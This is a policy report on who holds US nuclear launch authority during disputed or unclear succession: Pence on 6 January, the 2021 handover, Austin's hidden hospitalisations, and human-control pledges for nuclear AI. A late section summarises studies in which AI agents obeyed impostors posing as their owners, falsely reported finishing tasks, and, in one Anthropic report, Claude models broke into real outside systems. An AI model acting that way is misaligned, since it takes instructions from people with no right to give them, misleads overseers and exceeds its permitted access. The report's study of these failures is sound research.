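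At Trump's impeachment trial in February 2021, Stacey Plaskett, a House prosecutor, said that rioters at the top of a staircase had been within 100 feet of where Pence was sheltering. In June 2022 the committee put the gap between his path and theirs at 40 feet, according to News From The States' *Pence was within 40 feet of mob inflamed by Trump*. The two figures probably describe different moments. Pence's lawyer, Greg Jacob, who was with him, had heard the mob but did not know it was so close, TribLive reported. Jacob also said that agents wanted to drive Pence away, but Pence refused to get in the car.

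The defense official told CNN that the aide kept control of the satchel throughout. Trump was in the White House, so launch authority stayed with him. If he had died that afternoon, Vice President Pence would have become president while hiding from the mob. The next two in line, the speaker and the president pro tempore, had been in the same building as Pence.

Pence also behaved more like a commander in chief than Trump did. Milley told the January 6th Select Committee that in two or three calls Pence "issued very explicit, very direct, unambiguous orders" to defense officials, and told Christopher Miller, the acting defense secretary, to send in the military and the National Guard. The committee's *187 Minutes of Dereliction* says that Pence assumed the president's duties although he was outside the chain of command and had no constitutional power to give orders. Trump spent most of the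 afternoon watching television in a dining room near the Oval Office. According to Milley, Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, said they had to "kill the narrative that the Vice President is making all the decisions".

Pence's requests were sensible, and Miller could act on them as acting defense secretary. But if satellites had detected missiles at 3 p.m., the command center would have had to reach Trump for a nuclear order, even though defense officials were hearing from Pence, who had a satchel, and not from Trump.

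### What Strategic Command knew

The defense official told CNN that Strategic Command had not known on 6 January that Pence's aide might be in danger. It did not realize how serious the incident had been until 10 February, when prosecutors at the impeachment trial played security video of the group on the stairs.

This claim rests on one unnamed official. Two Democratic congressmen, Stephen Lynch and Jim Cooper, repeated it when they asked the Pentagon's inspector general for a review in March 2021, but they cited public reports and added no new evidence. In a later statement, quoted in The War Zone's *Security Surrounding Nuclear Football Being Officially Reviewed In Aftermath Of Capitol Siege*, they said that "Pentagon officials" in general had been unaware. CNN had reported only that it was unclear what top Pentagon officials knew. Milley knew that Pence was at the Capitol during the attack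 because he was talking to him on the phone, but there is no record of whether Milley thought about the satchel.

Experts agreed that the rioters could not have started a nuclear war. Vipin Narang, a political scientist at MIT, called the satchel "just a communication device" whose loss could not have led to a launch. Kingston Reif of the Arms Control Association worried instead that a thief could have shown the world the strike plans inside. He said this would have been a security breach "of almost incomprehensible proportions".

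Strategic Command also needed to know about the danger so that it could weigh, while the mob was in the building, whether to switch off Pence's system. Doing so would have protected the system from a thief, but would also have cut off the person most likely to need it next.

### The inspector general's evaluation

The inspector general's office opened its evaluation in July 2021, partly because of the riot. Lynch and Cooper had also cited a 2017 scuffle in Beijing, when Chinese security guards blocked the aide carrying Trump's satchel. According to the opening memorandum, *Evaluation of the DoD’s Notification Procedures for the Presidential Emergency Satchel* (Stone, 2021), the evaluation would assess whether the Pentagon had adequate procedures for alerting officials and responding if a satchel was "lost, stolen, or compromised".

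The DoD Office of Inspector General finished its *Evaluation of the DoD Processes and Procedures to Alert DoD Officials* (DODIG-2023-004) in October 2022 and released a heavily censored version in May 2024. Outsiders can read three conclusions because the censors left the headings in place.

| Conclusion | Evidence the public can read |
|---|---|
| The Joint Staff has sufficient procedures to alert officials if secret nuclear command materials are compromised | A paragraph on written instructions and exercises, and a few lines on monthly tests of conference calls |
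| The Pentagon has procedures to ensure that only the president can authorize the use of nuclear weapons | None under the heading |
| Compromised materials cannot be used to launch nuclear weapons | None under the heading |

Outsiders can partly check the conclusion about alerts. The evaluators write that the National Military Command Center holds regular exercises in which staff show that they know their roles. The evaluators also reviewed the Joint Staff's monthly records of how often its conference calls connect and fail. The released pages omit the success rates, so readers can confirm that the tests take place but not how well the system performs.

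The conclusion that stolen materials cannot launch weapons is probably right. Narang, Reif and CNN's defense official said the same. It also fits what is known about the launch process, since the codes that unlock the missiles are not in the satchel. But the public cannot tell whether the evaluators tested this or relied on what the Joint Staff told them, or whether they considered a thief who had taken both the satchel and a working authentication card.

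Near the end of their report, the evaluators repeat Milley's assurance to Pelosi that the launch process was safe. They may have had evidence for it, since the surrounding text is censored, but the readable part of the passage shows only that Milley said it.

The evaluation leaves unclear why, if the alert procedures were sufficient, Strategic Command reportedly learned of the danger on 6 January from a trial five weeks later. The most likely explanation is that nobody lost the satchel, and procedures for a lost, stolen or compromised satchel might not require an alert for one that is merely near a mob. Lynch and Cooper had asked about that case, in which the people guarding the satchel are in danger. The evaluation has a section defining "lost, stolen, or compromised", but censors removed the definition.

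The conclusion about presidential authorization matters most for a disputed presidency, because a procedure that lets only the president authorize a launch still depends on someone knowing who the president is. Even the full report might not help much with that problem, since the inspector general set out to study missing equipment.

### Noon on 20 January

At most inaugurations, the outgoing president's aide hands the satchel to the new president's aide on or near the platform. Trump refused to attend Biden's inauguration and flew to Florida with an aide and a satchel about three hours before Biden took over. AFP's *Delicate dance* (2021) describes this handover as the first transfer of power with a second active satchel.

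Nuclear weapons expert Stephen Schwartz explained the plan to CNN, in an article that KION also ran as *How Trump will hand off the ‘nuclear football’ to Biden*. Trump would have sole authority until 11:59:59 a.m. At noon, his aide would walk away from him and take the satchel back to Washington. A US official gave NBC News the same cutoff time, according to TheBlaze.

A reporter saw a satchel enter the Capitol on the morning of the inauguration. The War Zone's *The Nuclear Football Is Now Following President Joe Biden Around* (2021) points out that it might have been Pence's, since he was still vice president and attended the ceremony.

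The cards mattered more than the satchels. Biden would probably receive his card, along with a briefing, on inauguration morning. Narang described a "seamless cutover" at noon, when Biden's card would become valid and Trump's would expire.

Accounts differ on what would activate Biden's card. CNN's experts said it would become active at noon, but a New York Times article in the NZ Herald said his codes would go live when he took the oath. Biden took the oath about ten minutes before noon. If the oath activated his card, both his and Trump's cards worked for those minutes, though Biden had no right to use his yet. Under the same rule, if a ceremony ran late, nobody would have a working card from noon until the new president took the oath. Switching the cards at noon avoids both problems because the old term ends then, regardless of when the oath is taken.

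The Pentagon did not discuss its preparations, and most of these details come from outside experts who spoke beforehand. Scott Sagan, a Stanford specialist in nuclear command, saw no technical reason for the plan to fail, but thought Trump's absence added unnecessary risk. An enemy would have found it harder to exploit the transition if Trump and Biden had been on the same stage.

Garrett Graff, the historian of nuclear war planning, told Peterson (2021), in *How Will the 'Nuclear Football' Handoff Go Down*, that the end of Trump's authority mattered, not the expiry of his codes. After that, Trump could call the Pentagon and read out the correct code, but "he won't be seen as a valid voice". If a technician had forgotten to cancel Trump's card, the officers would have had to refuse him at 12:01 based on their own knowledge of the time and the election result.

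### What the handover depended on

Everyone who had to prepare for the handover knew the time months ahead. They also knew who the successor would be, because Congress had finished counting the electoral votes early on 7 January, after police cleared the Capitol. The officials who issued the cards, assigned the aides and answered the phones agreed on the time and the successor.

The transfer of launch authority did not require Trump's agreement. He had told his supporters on 6 January that the election was stolen, but his nuclear code card reportedly still stopped working on schedule. The system can therefore cope with a former president who rejects the result, as long as officials accept it. The rioters had tried to stop the count of electoral votes, which officials relied on to know who the successor was.

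When two people claim the office, at least some of this is missing.

| Situation | Time of the change | Successor | Agreement among officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inauguration of 2021 | Noon, known in advance | Biden | Yes |
| President disputes a declaration of inability | Whenever the vice president and cabinet act | The vice president, if the declaration is valid | Uncertain |
| New speaker displaces a cabinet member acting as president | Whenever the speaker resigns and takes over | Disputed | Uncertain |
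| Election still undecided on Inauguration Day | Noon, known in advance | Disputed | Uncertain |

Schwartz said that Trump would keep his authority until noon on 20 January unless the Twenty-Fifth Amendment was invoked. If Pence and the cabinet had declared Trump unable to serve on 12 January, launch authority would have moved that day, but the cards would still have been set to change on the 20th. The people responsible for the cards would have had to cancel Trump's at once and make sure that Pence had a working one, and Trump would probably have told them not to cancel his.

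Those people would then have had to decide who was president. Leaving both cards active would have let either man pass authentication, and canceling both would have left nobody able to order a response to an attack. Canceling one would in practice have settled the dispute over launch authority before Congress had met. The published accounts of the handover do not identify who would have made that choice.

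## Defense Secretary Austin's undisclosed hospital stays, 2023 to 2024

For parts of six days in the winter of 2023–24, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks was legally running the Pentagon without knowing it. Lloyd Austin was still the undisputed secretary of defense, but he had gone into the hospital twice without telling Hicks or the White House, and the Pentagon's internal notices did not call her acting secretary.

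The secretary of defense cannot order a nuclear strike and only advises the president during a decision conference. The secretary does pass on the president's ordinary military orders. On 11 January 2024, Austin gave the order from his hospital room to strike Houthi forces in Yemen, at President Joe Biden's direction.

The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) investigated the hospital stays. Its report, DODIG-2025-058, lists some duties for which a defense secretary needs secure communications at all times, including defending the country against air and missile attack. Most of the details are redacted.

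### How the secretary's powers move

Under federal law, the deputy takes over automatically when the secretary "dies, resigns, or is otherwise unable" to do the job, and nobody has to sign or announce anything.

An unconscious president keeps launch authority until the vice president and cabinet act, but an unconscious defense secretary's powers pass to the deputy at once, even if only the doctors know. The immediate transfer avoids a gap in authority but can leave everyone mistaken about who is in charge.

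The Pentagon also had a voluntary practice called a "transfer of authorities". When the secretary expected to be away from secure communications, staff announced by email that certain operational powers had moved to the deputy. They did this 34 times between Austin's swearing-in in January 2021 and his hospital admission on 1 January 2024. Austin, Hicks and their staffs thought that only those powers moved. The inspector general concluded that a secretary who cannot do the job loses all the powers of the office and the deputy becomes acting secretary, which means Hicks held powers she did not know she had.

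If Hicks had also fallen ill, the job would have passed to Christine Wormuth, the secretary of the Army. Nobody had told Wormuth she was next, and she had received no training for the job.

### December 2023 and January 2024

On 14 December Austin told a junior military assistant that he was having an "elective procedure" and wanted to transfer his authorities during it. The procedure was prostate cancer surgery under general anesthesia. He told Hicks only that he was taking the day off. The transfer began at 5 a.m. on 22 December and lasted 36 hours, and the email announcing it gave a lack of communications as the reason.

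On the evening of 1 January, complications left Austin in severe pain. His bodyguard called an ambulance and asked the operator to send it without lights or sirens. The bodyguard told investigators that Austin had requested this and had said they were not notifying anybody. Austin denied it, but the inspector general found the bodyguard more credible because his texts and statements that night matched his account. The secure phone was not in the ambulance during the 38-minute ride. Austin's guards said they would have stopped the ambulance if he needed the phone, but they had no agreement with the local emergency services to do so.

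Pentagon staff also send notices of the secretary's movements, which continuity planners consider extremely important for the order of succession. At 7:42 p.m. a notice listed Austin's destination by the code word for Walter Reed, the military hospital near Washington. Three minutes later a second notice changed the destination to "unscheduled event", and at 8:09 someone recalled the first. The first notice was correct, but Austin's staff made the record less informative to protect his privacy.

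The next morning Austin received several drugs that could have affected his thinking. In the early afternoon doctors moved him to intensive care. His physician advised transferring his authority because he was "unlikely to be able to devote full attention" to a military emergency that day. Stewart and Ali, reporting for Reuters, contrast his use of the drugs with a Pentagon spokesman's statement on 9 January that he had no indication of anything that would affect Austin's decisions.

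The transfer took effect at 2:22 p.m. Austin's military assistants arranged it because they could not get a secure phone to him, and he heard about it afterwards from his wife. His senior military assistant, Lieutenant General Ronald Clark, first told investigators he had made the decision. He later said it was not a decision and that the loss of communications had been a "trigger".

Hicks was on vacation in Puerto Rico, where her staff had set up secure equipment. An aide texted her about the transfer at 2:16, and she replied two minutes later that she would carry on as planned unless told otherwise. When her staff asked her to review something an hour later, she responded within about five minutes while walking down a street in San Juan. She was therefore well able to do the job, though she did not know the reason for the transfer.

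At 1:56 p.m. on 4 January, Hicks learned through the two chiefs of staff that Austin was in the hospital. Earlier that day, by her account, Austin's staff had told hers that he was reading his daily intelligence papers. His staff had actually been holding papers back since 2 January and later delivered them in one batch of several hundred pages. Austin's chief of staff, Kelly Magsamen, also told the White House on 4 January.

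Austin took back his powers at 7 p.m. on 5 January without consulting his doctors, because he felt "able to function". The Pentagon announced his hospital stay that day and said that Hicks had been prepared to exercise his powers "if required", although she had already been acting secretary for three days.

Doctors gave Austin moderate sedation for a procedure of about an hour on 6 January and another of about half an hour on 8 January. Both times he signed a form advising him to avoid for the next 24 hours any activities that required unimpaired mental ability. He did not transfer his powers or tell Hicks, and the inspector general found no evidence that anyone considered a transfer. Austin said he had insisted on remaining functional and had been able to talk to the doctors throughout.

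The inspector general made no medical judgment about whether Austin could do his job on those days. If he could not, Hicks became acting secretary again, without a notice, until he recovered. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Charles Brown, testified that any request Austin could not handle would have gone to her. No request came up that tested this.

| Period | What the Pentagon's notices recorded | Who held the secretary's powers by law |
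|---|---|---|
| 22–23 December | Austin out of communications, some powers with Hicks | Hicks, as acting secretary |
| Evening of 1 January to 2:22 p.m. on 2 January | Austin at an "unscheduled event", no transfer | Austin, unless his condition had already made him unable to serve |
| 2:22 p.m. on 2 January to 7 p.m. on 5 January | Austin out of communications, some powers with Hicks | Hicks, as acting secretary |
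| Procedures on 6 and 8 January | No transfer | Austin, unless sedation made him unable to serve |

### The missed call to the White House

NSPM-32, a presidential memorandum of January 2021, specifies what departments must report to the White House Situation Room. If a cabinet member is incapacitated, the department must telephone "within several minutes" and send a formal report within three hours. The National Military Command Center handles this reporting for the Pentagon.

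The command center did not have the information it needed. In December only Austin and his doctors knew that he would be unconscious. The center could not have worked this out from an email about communications, so the inspector general held Austin responsible for the missed report. In January his staff knew that he was in intensive care but not how sick he was. Magsamen texted a colleague that Austin "can't just go totally dark on his staff". One assistant believed the White House already knew, because someone at the hospital had said they would notify its medical unit, but the White House did not find out until more than 48 hours after the transfer.

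Witnesses who worked at the command center told investigators that they were not familiar with the reporting requirements in NSPM-32. They relied on a list issued by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, which covered the death, serious injury or capture of a senior official but not incapacitation, a term that NSPM-32 does not define. Even an officer who knew that the secretary was under anesthetic could have followed the list correctly and concluded that no report was required.

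The Federal Vacancies Reform Act also requires a department to notify Congress and the comptroller general, who heads Congress's audit office, "immediately" when a post like Austin's becomes vacant. The Pentagon sent the notices for both transfers between 9 and 11 January, after the audit office asked for one. Pentagon lawyers doubt that the law applies when a deputy takes over automatically. The inspector general thinks it does, but concedes the text is not entirely clear.

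### What the Pentagon changed

The Pentagon began changing its notices on 8 January and could use the new procedures when Austin returned to the hospital on 11 February. This time Magsamen told the White House before Austin arrived there. Austin transferred his powers at about 4:55 p.m., two hours after reaching the hospital, although he later remembered ordering the transfer before he left home. The inspector general thought it would have been prudent to transfer them before leaving.

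The first notice that evening included the reason for the transfer but did not identify Hicks as acting secretary, and a second notice 48 minutes later added her title but omitted the reason. Staff addressed the first notice to two former commanders instead of their successors. They also sent notices to two inactive Joint Staff email addresses, which were still inactive in June. The names of those addresses suggest that they belonged to the deputy directors for operations and their assistants. If so, the notices did not reach a mailbox of the officers who run decision conferences.

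A May 2024 directive made the new procedures permanent. Austin's drivers, guards and office staff must now report a loss of secure communications or a hospital admission that might leave the secretary incapacitated. Notices must name the acting secretary and give the reason. If officials doubt that a secretary is fit to return, the acting secretary can take the question to the president, whereas a vice president who has the same doubt about a president has no superior to ask.

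The inspector general found the directive much better than what came before, but not sufficient, and made 20 recommendations. The main ones ask the Pentagon to:

- define "medically incapacitated" and decide whether an ambulance ride, certain drugs or certain procedures should prompt officials to consider a transfer
- consider requiring a medical assessment and a recovery period before a secretary resumes work
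- give doctors a role in the process and settle what they may disclose
- make the conflicting rules on reporting to the White House consistent
- put the rules for movement notices in writing

Medical privacy law is an obstacle to disclosure. It lets doctors tell commanders about a soldier's condition when a mission requires it, but this exception does not cover a civilian secretary. Austin accepted all 20 recommendations on 3 January 2025, shortly before leaving office. The White House also changed federal guidelines because of the case, according to the Dayton Daily News article *Austin failed to tell Congress or the White House*.

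### Three readings of the risk

After the report came out, an unnamed senior defense official told reporters that it had found no break in command and control, and that either Austin or Hicks had always been fully prepared to support the president (CBS News, *Pentagon watchdog finds Lloyd Austin's hospitalization "unnecessarily" increased risks to national security*). The claim is fair for 2 to 5 January, when Hicks had the powers and the equipment. It is much less convincing for the ambulance ride, or for the following morning, when Austin kept his powers while taking drugs that could have affected his thinking.

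The inspector general's investigators found no harm to operations and no clear evidence that Austin was severely impaired while in charge, but they thought harm had been possible. In a press release, *Review of the Responsibilities and Actions* (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2025), Inspector General Robert Storch said that the risks to national defense "were increased unnecessarily". The evidence best supports this conclusion. No crisis tested the arrangements, so the lack of harm does not show that they would have worked.

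Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, went much further. In a letter to Biden, he and other Republican senators claimed that once Austin's office became vacant, "no one had control of the nuclear football" (Office of Senator Roger Wicker, *Chairman Wicker, SASC Republicans Demand Accountability After Inspector General Report*, 2025).

That claim is wrong. Biden was president throughout, so he kept sole authority to order a launch and didn't need to speak to Austin or Hicks first. No public account describes the defense secretary as having a nuclear satchel. Even if a nuclear order had to pass through the secretary, as some interpret the law, Hicks held that role. The letter may have been based on the assumption that "vacant" means nobody is doing the job. Under the Vacancies Act, an office is also vacant when its holder is unable to serve, and the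 deputy fills in at once.

Wicker's office has a stronger case when it complains that Congress did not know who was acting secretary. But the letter says this lasted "for days" in June 2024 as well, when one of the two unreported transfers lasted an hour and the other 35 minutes.

Austin's absence could still have affected a nuclear decision. Until 4 January, Biden would have expected Austin to join a decision conference. Officers might have spent some of the few available minutes looking for him or explaining why Hicks was on the line instead.

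The confusion could also, in a remote case, have affected who held launch authority, because the secretary of defense is sixth in line for the presidency. An attack on 3 January could have killed Biden and the five people ahead of Austin, who was in intensive care. Hicks would then have had a claim to be acting president if acting secretaries are in the line of succession, as the Continuity of Government Commission believed. If they are not, the attorney general would have been next. Hicks did not know that she was acting secretary, and the command center could not have learned it from the notice of 2 January.

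## What the rules on human control of nuclear AI say about which human

Governments have promised that a human will stay in control of nuclear weapons as AI enters the systems that warn of attacks and inform decisions. Two American texts name the president as the person who decides, but the statements that came out of talks with China don't specify who decides. None of these texts covers what a system should do if two people claim to be the human in control. People may also not know who is legally in charge. While Lloyd Austin was in intensive care in January 2024, almost nobody knew that Kathleen Hicks was legally in charge of the Pentagon.

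### Where AI is in use

The United States is modernizing its nuclear command, control and communications, the network that carries warnings to the president and orders to the forces. Public information about AI in that network concerns the steps before a launch decision.

Warning is the most automated part of nuclear command and control. According to Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), early-warning systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, and human operators interpret the results. In 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile.

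The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings in commercial technology, has announced plans for a tool that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss.

The known use of AI in communications is defending the network against hackers. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, mention this as one area of progress but write that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department is more interested in AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and it used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in the conventional war with Iran. It is unclear from the public record whether Strategic Command uses AI to prepare nuclear options.

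Nothing public suggests that software chooses or approves a nuclear strike.

Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, describes a faster pace in Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), writing that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to put AI into both conventional forces and nuclear command. Scharre and Depp are more specific about the Pentagon's priorities, so their account is the better guide to American nuclear systems themselves. But a president deciding on a launch also relies on ordinary intelligence, where AI is already common. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, the same is true of targeting, cyber operations and decision support, all of which can affect how leaders interpret a warning.

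No public account describes an AI tool that tracks who holds the president's powers. But a tool that pulls together intelligence in a crisis might well report that the president was dead or that the vice president had taken over, and officers with a few minutes to act might rely on it. Kimball warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgment. Agahi warns against relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them, and cites a strike in the Iran war, in which US forces used AI to identify possible targets much faster. The strike hit an elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026 and killed more than 150 people. Wrong information about who was alive in Washington would be dangerous in the same way.

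### What US policy and law require

The best-known American commitment is to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. It appears in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy.

In this sentence, the president makes the decision, but the human in the loop can be anyone who informs it or carries it out, such as a radar operator, a duty officer or a missile crew. This broad wording is useful because it covers the warning stage, where AI is most likely to be used. But like NSC-30, the 1948 paper that left nuclear decisions to "the Chief Executive", it names an office and doesn't cover doubt about who holds it.

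The review is policy, so no court would enforce it and a later president can replace it. The Trump administration may soon do so, since the title of the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) refers to the administration's "forthcoming" nuclear strategy review. Elbridge Colby has said that the Pentagon will not publish its current review, so the public might not learn of a change to the sentence on human control.

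Congress put something similar into law in December 2024. Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It mentions the functioning of the weapons, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions on nuclear use.

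An administration cannot drop this provision by rewriting its own guidance, but the provision is a statement of policy that uses the verb "should" and carries no penalty. Congress did not pass a stricter bill, introduced in 2023 by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, that would have denied federal money to any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

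Section 1638 is the only one of these texts that touches on the identity of the person giving the order, because it mentions validating communications. It protects the authentication of orders but does not address whether the sender is entitled to give them. A system that accepted a correctly coded order from a president who had just lost the powers of the office would therefore comply with the act's wording.

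### What the United States and China have said

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and, in the White House's words, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Scharre and Depp call China's public agreement a valuable first step. The joint affirmation was a political statement with no legal force and no way to check that either side complied.

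The Lima statement is narrower than the 2022 review because it covers only the decision, not the warnings and advice that lead to it. It also doesn't mention the president. The two countries may have had no other way to write it, since their chains of command differ and China discloses little about its own. But either country could satisfy the wording by having any human make the decision, including a colonel.

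The next statements came under Donald Trump, after a summit in Washington in September 2026. The White House announced a U.S.-China channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the administration's preferred term for AI, that was to meet by November.

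Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He later said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved". Both remarks are in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

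China's official account, by contrast, is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is Xi's position, not a joint one, and the account does not mention military decisions. The position was not new. Stan (2026) used the phrase "always under human control" in the headline of a report on China's position at the September summit. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches in Shenzhen, with Trump warning that regulation could hold back innovation.

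Bessent may well have described a real understanding that China chose not to publicize. His version is still weaker than the Lima statement in one respect, because a person who is "involved", such as someone watching a screen while a system runs, is not necessarily in control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Neither Bessent's remarks nor Xinhua's account mentions nuclear weapons, and neither repeats or withdraws what Biden and Xi said in 2024.

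| Text | Legal force | Which human | How to identify that person | What to do about rival claimants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Policy that a president can replace | The president decides, and unnamed people inform and carry out the decision | Nothing | Nothing |
| Defense authorization act for 2025, Section 1638 | Law, but only a statement of policy | The president decides, and unnamed people carry out the decision | AI should not compromise the validation of communications | Nothing |
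| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Political statement | Unspecified | Nothing | Nothing |
| Bessent's account, November 2026 | Spoken report of an understanding | "A human being" | Nothing | Nothing |
| China's account, November 2026 | Official summary of Xi's remarks | Unspecified | Nothing | Nothing |

A summit statement can't reasonably be expected to settle American succession law. The omission matters more in the two American texts, because engineers and officers could take them as requirements for a real system. If a former secretary of state and a new speaker of the House both called the National Military Command Center claiming to be acting president, a system that took orders from either of them would keep a human in the loop.

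### Proposals to make human control work

Kimball writes that the principle of a human in the loop is necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions, rules or ways to hold one another to account. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) also calls for security agreements that turn the principle into operational safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative asks what human control means if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, or if AI has sped up a crisis so much that they need AI to keep pace.

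The Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes a new round of fail-safe reviews, which are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of nuclear systems meant to make them as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. The United States held one in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, and Congress required another in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2022. The Initiative thinks AI undermines assumptions that earlier reviews may have relied on, including that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. It also points out that the people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

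A fail-safe review would be a good place to examine contested leadership, since a launch ordered by someone who had lost the office that morning would be unauthorized. Reviewers with the right clearances could find out how the command center learns of a change of president, which outsiders cannot do. They could also run the four-day dispute under the Twenty-Fifth Amendment as an exercise and see whose order the officers accept. The Nuclear Threat Initiative does not mention succession, and the inspector general's 2022 evaluation of the satchel suggests that reviewers tend to look for missing equipment unless someone asks them to check whether the person giving the order still has the authority to give it.

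Kimball proposes that the major nuclear powers make a formal, ideally binding, commitment to keep "effective human control" over any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also wants technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. A firebreak would be valuable against a malfunction, but if it could also stop a lawful order, somebody would need the power to lift it. The designers would have to decide who that was and how the system would recognize them.

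Kimball's other suggestion, that nuclear powers move away from plans for prompt retaliation, would help more when the leadership is in doubt. In the cases since 1973, officials could usually have worked out who held launch authority in an hour or two, but in an attack they would have had only minutes. A country that did not plan to launch before enemy missiles landed could use the extra time to find the vice president, count the cabinet's votes or take legal advice. Supporters of prompt launch reply that an attack might destroy the country's missiles or leaders before officials settled who was in charge.

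### The case for more automation

The more modest of two arguments for more automation is that it could improve warning. Agahi suggests that AI could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and could spot a faulty sensor from unusual readings. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, so this could prevent a disaster. It could also leave a president, or the people looking for one, more of the available time. But Agahi cautions that detecting a launch is easier than judging whether it is a genuine threat, which depends on political and military context that an AI system may lack.

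The more ambitious argument is for automating the response as well. In a 2019 article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, the deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that new missiles were leaving a president too little time to decide. They proposed considering an AI-based system that would detect an attack and direct nuclear forces according to responses chosen in advance. "Dead Hand" is the nickname of the Soviet Union's Perimeter system.

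An automated response would work even if nobody could find the president, and it would make an attack on the leadership less tempting to an enemy. But a president would still have chosen the response in advance. If that president had since died, resigned or lost power to the vice president, the system would be carrying out the instructions of someone who no longer held the president's powers. A successor could presumably change the instructions or switch the system off. In a disputed presidency, though, one claimant might switch it off and the other switch it back on, so the dispute would be over who controls the system instead of who can order a launch.

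### Whether AI agents can tell who may instruct them

If AI took any part in checking orders, it would have to judge claims about who was allowed to give them. There are no public tests of this in nuclear command systems, but researchers have tested general-purpose AI models on simpler versions of the problem.

In *Control Illusion*, a 2025 study, Yilin Geng and colleagues gave six leading models conflicting instructions, for example about the format of an answer. Developers usually put the instructions that should take priority in a "system" message and the rest in the user's message. The models did not reliably follow the instruction with priority. They were influenced more by cues about social standing, such as an appeal to authority or expertise, than by the formal distinction between system and user. Newer models may do better, but the result is worrying for any design in which a caller's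 claimed rank reaches the model as text.

*Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study led by Natalie Shapira, tested agents in more realistic conditions. Each agent had an owner, a memory, an email account and a chat account, and could run commands on a computer. Over two weeks, 20 researchers interacted with the agents, some as ordinary users and some trying to cause trouble. The study describes 11 failures. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed private information and sometimes reported finishing tasks that they had not finished.

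In one of these cases, a researcher posed as an agent's owner. The agent detected the deception in a channel where it could compare the impostor with the real owner. In a new private conversation without that history, it accepted the false identity and carried out instructions that only the owner should have been able to give. The information that exposed the impostor still existed, but the agent did not look for it.

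Anthropic's September 2026 report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

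The impersonation case applies poorly to authentication, because the command center checks a secret code over protected lines, so using the president's name would not be enough. The researchers also gave their agents wide permissions and weak safeguards to find failures, and 11 cases cannot show how often such failures would occur in a more carefully built system.

The evidence is more relevant to entitlement. An AI system that had to decide whether the cabinet had validly declared a president unable to serve would have to weigh messages, news reports and legal claims, some of them from people with a strong motive to mislead it. Anthropic's finding suggests that a model set up to assume one person is president might discount later evidence that someone else had taken over the office, much as the Claude models kept assuming they were in a simulation. That is an inference from hacking tests,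 though, and a model might be more cautious if its designers had trained it to expect such changes.

The alternative is a group of officers and officials, who also make mistakes about succession, as Lyndon Johnson's White House did in 1964.

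## How an automated system could establish who holds launch authority

Officers who doubt a caller's right to the office can ask questions and use their judgment. Engineers building an automated check would have to decide in advance what counts as proof. They could choose among four rules:

- **Credentials:** accept an order from anyone whose codes are valid.
- **Register:** look up the office-holder in a signed, time-stamped record and accept orders only from that person.
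- **Quorum:** ask several independent officials who holds the office, and accept a claimant once enough of them agree.
- **Hold:** stop all orders while two people claim the office, and refer the dispute to people.

The United States now relies mainly on credentials, backed by officers who can object. Published proposals for nuclear command include parts of the register and quorum rules, but nobody seems to have compared all four as designs for an automated system, so the comparison here is this report's own analysis. It covers only who holds launch authority, which a system could establish while leaving every launch to people.

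### Valid codes and an official register

The credential rule is fast and easy to automate, and it needs only one living person with a card. But a code proves only that the caller has it. In Knight-Boyle's version of how Ronald Reagan's card was lost, the FBI recovered it from a hospital trash can, where someone else might have found it first.

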